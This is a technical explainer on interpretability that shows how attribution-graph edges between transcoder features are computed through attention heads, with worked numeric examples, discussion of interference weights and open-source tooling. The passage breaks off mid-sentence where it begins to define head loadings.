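$$0.75\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding this to $(0, 2)$ gives $(0.5, 8)$, and the dot product with $e_j$ is $0.25 + 8 = 8.25$.

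The backward reading starts from $W_{OV}^\top e_j = (2, 0.5)$. The target responds twice as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first at its own position, but through the head it responds four times as strongly to the first as to the second. Multiplying $(2, 0.5)$ by the attention weight of 0.75 gives $(1.5, 0.375)$, and the dot product with $(4, 0)$ is again 6.

This OV matrix passes both dimensions of the stream, which a real head can't do because it is narrower than the stream. Changing the matrix's top right entry from 1 to 0 imposes this limit. The edge from $i$ stays at 6, but the head now maps $d_k$ to zero, so feature $k$ keeps only its residual contribution of 2.

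### What changes with the prompt

The factors of the edge fall into two groups:

$$E_{i\to j} = \underbrace{a_i\,\alpha^h_{q,p}}_{\text{this prompt}} \; \times \; \underbrace{e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i}_{\text{every prompt}}.$$

The activation and the attention weight come from the recorded run, as do the normalisation factors in a real model. The product of the remaining factors is the virtual weight, which depends only on the trained weights of the model and the transcoders. In the example, the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$ is 2, whatever the activation or attention weight. If the head divided its attention equally between the two positions, the edge from $i$ would fall from 6 to 4, and if feature $i$ were inactive, the edge would be zero.

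This suggests ignoring the prompt and tabulating all the virtual weights, which would give something like a wiring diagram of the model, valid for any text. Dunefsky and colleagues had some success with this approach when they studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, following strong virtual weights through one head back to features for two-digit numbers. But a virtual weight is generally hard to interpret by itself, because it can be large for two unrelated features.

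### Interference

Every pair of features in suitable layers has a virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "interference" for large virtual weights between features that never interact in practice. For example, they listed the largest virtual weights through the residual stream for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features at the top had no clear connection with games.

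In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trace the problem to superposition. Because the features' directions overlap, the weights that connect them overlap too. They demonstrate this with a small network that must compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then restore them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but a 100-by-100 table of weights that passes through 20 dimensions can't have that form, so some weights between different features must be nonzero.

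They trained this network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. We would expect this if interference is a by-product of compression rather than something the network needs.

Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

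Ameisen and colleagues measured how many virtual weights could have any effect in their 18-layer language model. They sampled 1,000 features, spread evenly over the layers, from those that were active on addition problems and appeared in their pruned graphs. They computed all the incoming and outgoing virtual weights of these features, and counted a weight as unused if the two features it connects were never active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

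The smallest weights were very often unused. More surprisingly, a significant share of the extremely large positive weights were also unused, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to whether the connection matters. Ameisen and colleagues say the result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because two features that are never active together in 150 million tokens might still be active together elsewhere. The test is also ambiguous for negative weights, because a source that strongly suppresses its target may be the reason the two are never active together.

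This evidence concerns connections through the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) provides evidence that includes attention heads. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation and expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, including weights that run through OV matrices to features and to logits.

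In this model they could measure whether a weight helped by removing it and checking whether the loss on the training text rose or fell. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to a logit promotes "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight made the predictions worse whenever it affected the output. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. This was also true of weights that led to features, including those through attention heads, though they tended to affect the output less than weights that led to logits.

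They also found a case where virtual weights mislead because signals from two routes offset each other. One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, but its largest positive direct weights came from token positions, which suggested that it responded to a particular place in the text. The attention heads carried a position signal to the same feature with the opposite sign, and the two signals added up to a nearly constant amount. Position therefore had little effect on when the feature was active, even though the position weights were large on both routes.

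Interference is much less of a problem in a graph for one prompt, because the graph contains only active features. Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. If both features in an interfering pair are active, the edge between them is still correct for that prompt, because one feature did change the other's input.

### Averaging over text

Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways to remove interference from a table of virtual weights. One is to consider only features that are active in a narrow domain. When they did this for two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for answers ending in 5.

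The other is to weight each virtual weight by how the two features behave on real text. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$ through the residual stream. The expected residual attribution is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij},$$

where the average runs over many tokens and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. This is the average size of the residual contribution, counting only tokens where the target is active. If the two features are never active at the same token, it is zero, however large $V_{ij}$ may be.

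Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, the target-weighted expected residual attribution:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

For example, suppose the target is active on 20 of 1,000 tokens. On ten of them, the target has an activation of 3 and the source has an activation of 4. On the other ten, the target has an activation of 1 and the source is inactive. The expected residual attribution is then $0.04\,V_{ij}$, which is small mainly because the target is active on only 2% of tokens. The target-weighted version is $3\,V_{ij}$. The factor of 3 is the source's average activation with each token weighted by the target's activation, so the target's rarity no longer matters.

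When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game-name feature's connections by the target-weighted measure, many more of the top connections made sense. The most sensible ones from the original list, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

However, the measure also ranks many extremely small virtual weights at the top if their features are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the measure is an unreliable way to read weights, because its results can differ greatly from the weights themselves and depend on the choice of text. The measure also handles inhibition badly, since a source that always silences its target gets a score of zero, the same as an unrelated feature.

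Averages like these seem better suited to discarding weights than to identifying the useful ones. Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a related measure, based on how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities, gives results similar to both averages. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the tiny model's loss by only 0.01 nats. But the weights with large effects included both the most harmful and the most helpful ones.

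### Why there is no such table for attention

Both averages cover only the residual stream, where source and target are at the same token. The single-head edge shows what a version for attention would need. In place of the source's activation at the target's own position, it would average the activations that the head collects from all positions:

$$V^{h,\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbf{1}(a_{j,q} > 0) \sum_{p \le q} \alpha^h_{q,p}\, a_{i,p}\Big]\; e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i.$$

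Here $a_{i,p}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$. The average has to be over the product of the attention weight and the activation. Averaging them separately would miss a head that rarely attends anywhere in particular but always attends to the tokens where feature $i$ is active.

It would also be harder to find unused weights. A softmax gives every available position a weight above zero, so a source and a target that occur anywhere in the same text, in the right order, count as connected. One would have to judge by the size of the average, not by whether the two features are ever connected. The tables would also be large. With Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders for GPT-2 small, a single head has about 604 million virtual weights for each pair of layers it connects.

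Ameisen and colleagues consider computing the virtual weights through every head, and see two obstacles. The first is that these weights are of little use without an understanding of what determines where heads attend. In the two-position example, the virtual weight of 2 produces an edge of 6 when the attention weight is 0.75, but the edge would be 0.08 if the attention weight were 0.01. Averaging over text gives the head's typical attention weight but doesn't explain it, so we can't use the average to predict what the head will do on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

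The second obstacle is that heads form chains. One head can copy information from "Jordan" to "plays", and a head in a later layer can copy it from "plays" to "of". The virtual weight of this route contains both heads' OV matrices, so no table for single heads includes it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting longer chains. Ameisen and colleagues think a solution will probably require dictionary methods for attention, which would learn interpretable attention features or replacement heads.

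## How are edges computed across many heads, positions and layers?

Most pairs of features in a graph have several attention layers between them. A feature that writes to the residual stream in layer 3 can reach a feature in layer 10 through one head in any of seven layers, or through several heads in a row. If both features are at the same token, it can also reach the later feature without passing through a head. The edge is the sum of the contributions from all these paths. Ameisen and colleagues write out this sum in an appendix but compute it without listing its terms.

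### One step per layer

Suppose a feature adds a vector to the stream at one position. The next attention module leaves that vector where it is, because the module only adds to the stream. Each head also multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and adds a share of the result at the same position and at every later one. With the attention weights fixed, and leaving out constants, the layer changes the stream vector at position $q$ like this:

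$$x_q \;\longrightarrow\; x_q + \sum_h \sum_{p \le q} \alpha^h_{q,p}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_p.$$

The next attention layer does the same to the result, and so on up to the target. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each path, where a path takes exactly one step in every attention layer between the source and the target. There are two kinds of step:

- a residual step, which stays at the same position and multiplies the vector by the identity matrix $I$;
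- a head step, which goes from position $p'$ to position $q'$ through a head $h$ and multiplies the vector by $\alpha^h_{q',p'}\,W_{OV}^h$.

In a real model, each head step also includes the recorded normalisation factor for the stream entering the head.

The matrix for a whole path is the product of the matrices for its steps. Adding up the matrices of all the paths from position $p$ to position $q$ gives the frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in the stream at the source into the resulting change at the target. If the source writes in layer $\ell_s$ and the target reads in layer $\ell_t$,

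$$J^{\ell_s\to\ell_t}_{q,p} = \sum_{\text{paths } p\to q} \pi_{\ell_t}\cdots\pi_{\ell_s+2}\,\pi_{\ell_s+1}, \qquad E_{i\to j} = a_i\; e_j^\top J^{\ell_s\to\ell_t}_{q,p}\, d_i,$$

where $\pi_m$ is the matrix for the step in layer $m$. The single-head formula is the special case in which one step goes through a head and all the others are residual.

The MLPs in between also add to the stream, but this calculation treats what they add as constant. Effects that run through an MLP are counted in the edges to and from its features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter, and these lead to the "DAG" logit. The word features also have edges straight to the logit. These direct edges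 include only the paths through heads and the residual stream, so they leave out the effect through the first-letter features, which is a chain of two edges.

### Where a path can go

A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the positions along a path never decrease. A path from "Jordan" to "of" can stop at "plays", "the" or "sport", and it can stay at any of these for several layers. It can't pass through "Michael", which comes before "Jordan", or through anything after "of".

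For two features at the same position, this rule leaves little choice. A path that moved to a later token could never come back, so every head step has to be one in which the head attends from the token to itself. The edge weight is then

$$w_{i\to j} = e_j^\top \Big(I + \sum_{h \in \ell_t} \alpha^h_{p,p} W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdots\Big(I + \sum_{h \in \ell_s+1} \alpha^h_{p,p} W_{OV}^h\Big)\, d_i,$$

with one bracket for each attention layer between the features. Taking $I$ from every bracket gives $e_j^\top d_i$, the direct connection through the residual stream, which is the same on every prompt. The other terms depend on how much each head attends to its own token, so even an edge between two features at one position changes with the prompt. At the very first token there is nothing else to attend to, and every head has a weight of 1 on itself.

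The rule does not always hold in image models. In FLUX, the model that Mazur and colleagues studied, a path can leave an image patch and return to it, or go from a text token to a patch and back to the text.

### Two heads in a row

Let head $h$ be in one layer and head $g$ in a later one. A path that uses both goes from $p$ to some middle position $m$ through $h$, and then from $m$ to $q$ through $g$. The two OV matrices are the same wherever the middle position is, so adding up these paths only requires adding up the attention weights:

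$$\sum_{m=p}^{q} \alpha^g_{q,m}\,\alpha^h_{m,p}\; W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h = (A^g A^h)_{q,p}\; W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h.$$

This has the form of a single head with attention pattern $A^g A^h$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h$. Like any attention pattern, $A^g A^h$ has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to one.

For example, suppose $h$ attends from "plays" to "Jordan" with weight 0.6, and $g$ attends from "of" to "plays" with weight 0.5. The composed head then attends from "of" to "Jordan" with weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through "plays", plus any weight through other tokens. It can carry information from "Jordan" to "of" even if neither head attends from "of" to "Jordan".

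A path through head $h$ and then head $g$ carries useful information only if the product of their OV matrices is not close to zero. Each head reads only a small part of the residual stream. If $h$ writes in directions that $g$ doesn't read, the product is close to zero and the path contributes almost nothing, whatever the attention weights are. Longer chains work the same way, with one more attention pattern and one more OV matrix for each added head.

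### Features that write to several layers

A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes to the residual stream once, so all its paths to the target run through the attention modules of layers $\ell_s+1$ to $\ell_t$.

A cross-layer feature writes again in every later layer, and each write has fewer attention layers ahead of it. Ameisen and colleagues add them up:

$$E_{i\to j} = a_i \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_j^\top J^{\ell\to\ell_t}_{q,p}\, d_i^{\ell}.$$

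The sum stops at $\ell_t - 1$ because the target reads the stream before the feature writes to the target layer's MLP output.

Take a source in layer 3 and a target in layer 6. The three writes that count are these:

| Write | Attention layers between it and the target |
|---|---|
| $d_i^{3}$ | 4, 5 and 6 |
| $d_i^{4}$ | 5 and 6 |
| $d_i^{5}$ | 6 |

If the features are at different positions, at least one head has to move information between them. A head in layer 4 can carry only the first write, while a head in layer 6 can carry all three. The edge is a single number that doesn't show which of the writes produced it.

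### The two-position example with a second layer

The earlier example had one head $h$, with the OV matrix and attention weights

$$W_{OV}^h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha^h_{2,1} = 0.75, \qquad \alpha^h_{2,2} = 0.25.$$

We now add a second attention layer with one head $g$, and the target $j$ reads the residual stream after this layer. The OV matrix of $g$ is the identity, and at position 2 the head attends equally to positions 1 and 2, so $\alpha^g_{2,1} = \alpha^g_{2,2} = 0.5$. The calculation also uses $\alpha^h_{1,1}$, which is 1 because position 1 is the first token. As before, feature $i$ is at position 1 with $a_i = 4$ and $d_i = (1, 0)$, and the target is at position 2 with $e_j = (0.5, 1)$.

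Four paths lead from feature $i$ to the target. The virtual weight is 2 for any path that uses $h$, and $e_j^\top d_i = 0.5$ for the path that doesn't.

| Step in layer 1 | Step in layer 2 | Attention weights | Virtual weight | Path weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, from 1 to 2 | residual | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| residual | $g$, from 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $h$, from 1 to 1 | $g$, from 1 to 2 | 1 × 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
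| $h$, from 1 to 2 | $g$, from 2 to 2 | 0.75 × 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The path weights add up to an edge weight of 3.5, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge of 14, compared with 6 without the second layer. The last two rows represent the composed head. Its attention weight from position 2 to position 1 is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.875$. Multiplying this by the virtual weight of 2 gives 1.75, the sum of the two rows.

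Feature $k$, at position 2 with $a_k = 2$ and $d_k = (0, 1)$, also has four paths, all staying at position 2. Their weights are 1, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.0625, which sum to an edge weight of 1.6875. Multiplying by $a_k$ gives an edge of 3.375. Together the two edges predict a pre-activation of 17.375.

A forward pass gives the same number. The stream starts as $(4, 0)$ at position 1 and $(0, 2)$ at position 2. After the first layer, the two vectors are

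$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\8\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Head $g$ then adds half of each to position 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\8\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}4\\8\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.75\\16\end{pmatrix}.$$

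The dot product with $e_j$ is $1.375 + 16 = 17.375$. Repeating the pass without feature $k$, but with the same attention weights, gives a final vector of $(2, 13)$ and a pre-activation of 14, equal to the edge from $i$ alone.

### Why nobody lists the paths

Paths are easy to write out for two layers with one head each, but their number multiplies with every layer. With 8 heads per layer, there are 9 choices at each layer, the 8 heads and the residual step. Ten layers give $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which gives $13^{11}$, or about 1.8 trillion, sequences from the first MLP to the last.

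These figures don't include the choice of positions. A sequence with a head step in all ten layers has nine stops between its start and its end. Each stop can be at any position from the first feature's to the second's, as long as the path never moves to an earlier position. If the two features are 20 tokens apart, there are about 10 million ways to place the stops for that one sequence of heads.

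The sum is far easier to compute than every term separately. In the example, three of the four paths pass through $g$, and one can add up everything that arrives at a position before applying the OV matrix of $g$, because applying the matrix to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. The forward pass did this, keeping one vector at each position after each layer, so it needed each head only once. For ten layers of 8 heads, that means running 80 heads instead of following 3.5 billion sequences.

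### One backward pass for each target

The same merging works from the target back to the sources. This is what backpropagation does when a model is in training, so standard software already contains the necessary code. The difference is that training computes the derivative of the real model, and an edge is a derivative of the frozen one. A stop-gradient on each nonlinear part turns the first into the second. Ameisen and colleagues give the formulas, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the procedure in more practical detail. After an ordinary forward pass that records the feature activations, it goes like this:

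1. Put stop-gradients on the outputs of the MLPs, on the attention patterns and on the normalisation denominators. The only routes left for a gradient are the residual stream and the value and output matrices of the heads.
2. Choose a target feature and inject its encoder vector $e_j$ as the gradient at the input of its MLP, at its own token position. For a logit, inject the token's unembedding vector minus the average one, at the final residual stream.
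3. Run one backward pass. It leaves a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position.
4. Take the dot product of each source's decoder vector with the gradient at the place where that source writes. For a cross-layer feature, do this for each layer it writes to and add the results. This gives the edge weight.
5. Multiply by the source's activation to get the edge. For embeddings and error vectors, the dot product is already the edge.
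6. Repeat from step 2 for the next target.

Hanna and Ameisen mention an equivalent way to do step 2, which is to compute the dot product of $e_j$ with the residual stream and then use the software to differentiate the result.

In the two-layer example, the pass starts with $(0.5, 1)$ at position 2. Going back through $g$ leaves $(0.75, 1.5)$ at position 2, which is the original vector plus half of it again, and $(0.25, 0.5)$ at position 1. Going back through $h$ uses the transpose of its OV matrix:

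$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.25\end{pmatrix} + 0.75\begin{pmatrix}3\\0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.5\\1.3125\end{pmatrix}$$

at position 1, and $(1.5, 1.6875)$ at position 2. The dot product with $d_i$ is 3.5 and the dot product with $d_k$ is 1.6875. One pass has produced both edge weights, and it would have produced a thousand others at the cost of one more dot product each.

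The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs limits each edge to direct effects. Without it, the edge from a word feature to the "DAG" logit would also include the effect that passes through the first-letter features, and the edges of those features already include that effect.

The injected vector doesn't have to belong to a feature or a token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, inject the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. In their motivating example, the model reads a neutral report that quotes a toxic message and continues the report with the harmless word "removed". A graph for that word may not show how the model recognised the toxicity, so they build one for the probe's score, which addresses this directly. For the same prompts, the two kinds of graph shared a core of nodes,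 but each also had many nodes that the other lacked.

### Checking the sum

Each target's incoming edges should add up to its pre-activation, apart from biases:

$$\text{pre-activation of } j = b_j + \sum_s E_{s\to j}.$$

The sum runs over all features, embeddings and error nodes that can reach the target, and $b_j$ collects the constants. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pre-activation as the sum of the incoming edges, but their accompanying formula sums $w_{s\to j}$, the edge weights without the activations. This must be a slip, because in the two-layer example the edge weights add up to 5.1875 and the pre-activation is 17.375.

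In their formula, the transcoder encoder has no bias, so $b_j$ doesn't appear either. But many transcoders do have biases. The target's encoder bias is added directly to $b_j$. A decoder bias from an earlier transcoder enters the residual stream as a constant vector, so it contributes its dot product with the gradient at that layer, summed over positions. Constants from the attention modules contribute in the same way.

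This check catches many programming mistakes. For example, if a stop-gradient is missing from the attention patterns, the total will usually be wrong, for the same reason that Gradient × Input failed in transformers. But the check only tests the total, so a graph can pass with incorrect edges if an error credits one source with part of another's contribution.

### How the cost grows

Every target needs its own backward pass, and these passes take up most of the time. Ameisen and colleagues report that the computation required grows linearly with the number of active features. That number grows with the length of the prompt. At around a hundred active features per token, a 100-token prompt has about 10,000 active features and needs about as many passes. A prompt ten times as long needs ten times as many passes, and each pass covers ten times as many tokens, so the total computation grows at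 least a hundredfold.

Storage is also a problem. The natural way to store the graph is as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row for each target and a column for each source. At four bytes per entry, the matrix for 10,000 features has 100 million entries and takes 0.4 gigabytes. For 100,000 features, it has 10 billion entries and takes 40 gigabytes, about half the memory of a large data-centre GPU.

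One could instead run the calculation forward, injecting each source's decoder vector and measuring its effect on every later feature. A complete graph would need about as many passes either way, because most nodes are both sources and targets. But working backward makes it possible to start from the output and stop early. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes do this with a queue. They first compute the edges into the logits, then repeatedly take from the queue the feature with the greatest known influence on the logits and compute the edges into it. Influence here counts every chain of edges from the feature to the output, so later passes can change the order of the queue.

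Hanna and Ameisen start from the most likely next tokens, taking just enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. They stop after the 7,500 most influential features. On prompts that were mostly a sentence or two long, computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Mazur and colleagues needed a stricter limit because an image in FLUX has 1,024 positions and the prompt adds another 512. They allowed a thousand backward passes per graph, which took about 40 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU. They rank unprocessed features by the size of their edges into processed ones, weighting each edge by how strongly the processed feature affects the target. When the passes run out, they combine the remaining features into special nodes. This keeps the sums nearly intact, but the graph no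 longer shows which features made those contributions.

Under a cap of this kind, a feature that never got its own backward pass can still appear as a source, because the pass for a later target finds it. However, its incoming edges are missing, so it looks like the start of an explanation even though the search just stopped there.

### Open implementations

Ameisen and colleagues did not release their code for the calculation, and for a while there was no public version. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released another library, attribute, at about the same time. Circuit-tracer takes a model, a transcoder for each of its MLPs and a single prompt, and returns the adjacency matrix. It can also prune the graph, display it and run interventions.

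One older method for building feature graphs set each active feature to zero and reran the model. This takes one forward pass per feature and measures the feature's total effect, not its edges. Faster ones estimated the effects from gradients, but less accurately, because the functions involved weren't linear. Hanna and colleagues get exact edges from a gradient because the frozen model is linear. They extended open-source work from models with about 2 billion parameters to models with 14 billion.

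Circuit-tracer runs on a single GPU. A set of transcoders is often much larger than its model, so by default the library leaves the decoder vectors on disk and loads them as needed. It then uses about as much memory as the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B, which a free online GPU can provide, and up to 40 for larger models. Memory remains a problem for long prompts because of the adjacency matrix, so users can limit the number of nodes.

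Newer versions support more models. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the PyPI description of version 0.5.0, lists transcoders for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and for Google's Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma-3 models need an alternative backend that is still experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. By default, the software processes 256 targets at a time, so it needs about 30 batches to cover the usual limit of 7,500 features.

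Circuit-tracer requires transcoders trained for the model being studied. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer to compute the edges. The main demonstration used Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. Each feature has a decoder vector for its own layer and every later one, so the decoders contain about 18 billion numbers, compared with about one billion parameters in the model itself. The library divides the features among several GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold them all. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the stored activations used for training from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

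Training therefore takes most of the computing time. That run used 136 GPU-hours, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Once the transcoder is trained, computing a graph for a short prompt takes seconds or minutes. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that all the experiments in their study of five Qwen-3 models need about one GPU-day on a card with 140 gigabytes of memory, although they used existing transcoders. They also suggest having 3 terabytes of disk space for the models, transcoders and graphs.

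### Paths that cancel

An edge is the signed sum of the contributions from its paths. Attention weights are never negative, but virtual weights can be, so one path can raise the target's pre-activation while another lowers it. When this happens, the edge gives only their net effect.

One change to the two-layer example shows this. If the OV matrix of $g$ is $-0.75$ times the identity, the path that uses only $h$ still has a weight of 1.5, but the three paths through $g$ now have weights of $-0.1875$, $-0.75$ and $-0.5625$, which add up to $-1.5$. The edge from $i$ to $j$ is then exactly zero, even though the path through $h$ alone contributes $+6$, because the paths through $g$ contribute $-6$.

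Zero is correct in the sense that removing feature $i$ while keeping the attention weights fixed would not change the target's pre-activation. But a reader of the graph would conclude that the two features are unrelated, and pruning would delete the edge anyway. The balance could be different on another prompt. For example, if $g$ attended only to position 2 and everything else stayed the same, the path weights would be 1.5 and $-1.125$ and the edge would be 1.5. A change in one head can therefore produce quite different edges between the same features on two prompts, and neither graph would show which head changed.

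The newline feature in the tiny language model, whose two position signals offset each other, is a real case of much the same thing.

Later sums can also hide contributions. A cross-layer feature may push the target up through its write to one layer and down through its write to the next, and these effects can cancel when summed. Mazur and colleagues sum each feature's edges over all image positions, which makes their graphs about ten times smaller, but they acknowledge that this can hide cancellation between positions. A feature that raises the target from one image patch and lowers it by the same amount from another has no edge in the final graph. This information is easy to recover because the separate edges are computed before the final sum.

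Cancellation between paths is harder to measure within a single edge. It requires comparing the edge with the sum of its paths' absolute values. The backward pass is fast only because it merges paths as soon as they meet, and the absolute values of the individual paths can't be recovered from the merged sum. An exact measurement would therefore require computing billions of paths separately. The practical alternative is to include only a manageable subset, such as paths with a single head step.

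## Which attention heads carried an edge?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit at the end, so attention heads must have copied the name forward. But the edge is a single number summed over every path through every head between the two nodes, so different heads could have produced the same number. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) argues that for many prompts the crucial question is which heads carried an edge and why they attended where they did, and it calls graphs without this information useless for such prompts.

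### Dividing up a long edge

If only one attention layer lies between two features, each path between them passes through at most one head, so its contribution to the edge can be assigned to that head or to none. With more layers, a path can pass through several heads, and there is no obvious way to assign its contribution to any one of them.

One way to measure a head's share is to block the head and see how much of the edge is left. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, define the share of head $h$ as

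$$E_{i\to j}(h) = E_{i\to j} - E_{i\to j}^{\,\text{without } h},$$

where the last term is the edge computed with an extra stop-gradient on $h$. The share includes every path that uses $h$, even if the path also uses other heads.

The shares therefore don't add up to the edge weight. In the example with two attention layers, the edge weight from $i$ to $j$ was 3.5. Without $g$, only the path with weight 1.5 remains, so the share of $g$ is 2. Without $h$, only the path with weight 0.25 remains, so the share of $h$ is 3.25. The two shares sum to 5.25 because both include the paths through both heads, which have weights 1 and 0.75.

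These shares are good enough for ranking heads, but they take a lot of computation. Each target needs an extra backward pass for every head between it and its sources, which can mean more than a hundred per target in GPT-2 small. Draye and colleagues computed shares for heads and for individual pairs of positions within a head, which took several hours per graph.

### One attention layer per edge

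Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by putting features at every layer, so that an edge crosses at most one attention layer. Several heads in that layer can still carry the same edge, but they act in parallel and their contributions add up. A route through two heads, such as from "Jordan" to "plays" and then from "plays" to "of", becomes two edges with a feature between them, and each edge has its own list of heads.

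They experimented with three sources for these extra features: multi-token transcoders, sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, and sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

A multi-token transcoder is a sparse substitute for an attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe its three parts. An encoder computes feature activations at every source token, an attention step moves the activations to other tokens, and a decoder writes the result to the stream there. The attention step uses the original heads' recorded patterns, and each feature $f$ has its own mixture of them:

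$$A^f = c^f_0\, I + \sum_h c^f_h\, A^h.$$

Training sets the coefficients $c^f_h$, which then stay the same on every prompt and show directly which heads a feature relies on. The identity matrix $I$ lets a feature stay at its own token.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Other features were for induction, in which a model repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. These relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

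A sparse autoencoder on the attention output learns features from the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. The added features showed at which layer and token attention had acted, but they helped less than the researchers had hoped because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. They also have no fixed link to particular heads. The researchers could display only the tokens where a feature arrived, while a multi-token transcoder also shows where it came from. The main advantage of attention-output features is convenience, since they can be learned from one token's activations at a time.

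For their graphs, Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream and computed edges between adjacent layers from gradients. With the two alternatives, reconstruction errors accumulated in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Both alternatives reconstruct only what a layer adds to the stream, so early errors remain and later ones add to them. An autoencoder on the stream instead reconstructs the whole vector at each layer.

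However, in a graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain the "correct answer" features they found on the token "1945", because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Because the graph has no transcoders, effects through MLPs are no longer linear. This brings back the difficulty with Polish and English surnames that led Dunefsky and colleagues to use transcoders. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their edges through MLPs may be hard to interpret or may apply only to one prompt. The part of an edge that goes directly through attention is still linear once the attention weights are fixed.

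In an earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted sparse autoencoders and transcoders into the model together. This made the OV and MLP circuits strictly linear and let the researchers compute each node's effect without a linear approximation. But each inserted module introduces reconstruction error, and these errors can accumulate, which Kamath and colleagues wanted to avoid.

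### The head loading

With features at every layer, the part of an edge that one head carries has a simple formula. Kamath and colleagues call it the head loading. Let $i$ be a feature at position $p$, and $j$ a feature at position $q$ one layer later, with autoencoder decoder vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$. The loading of head $h$ is

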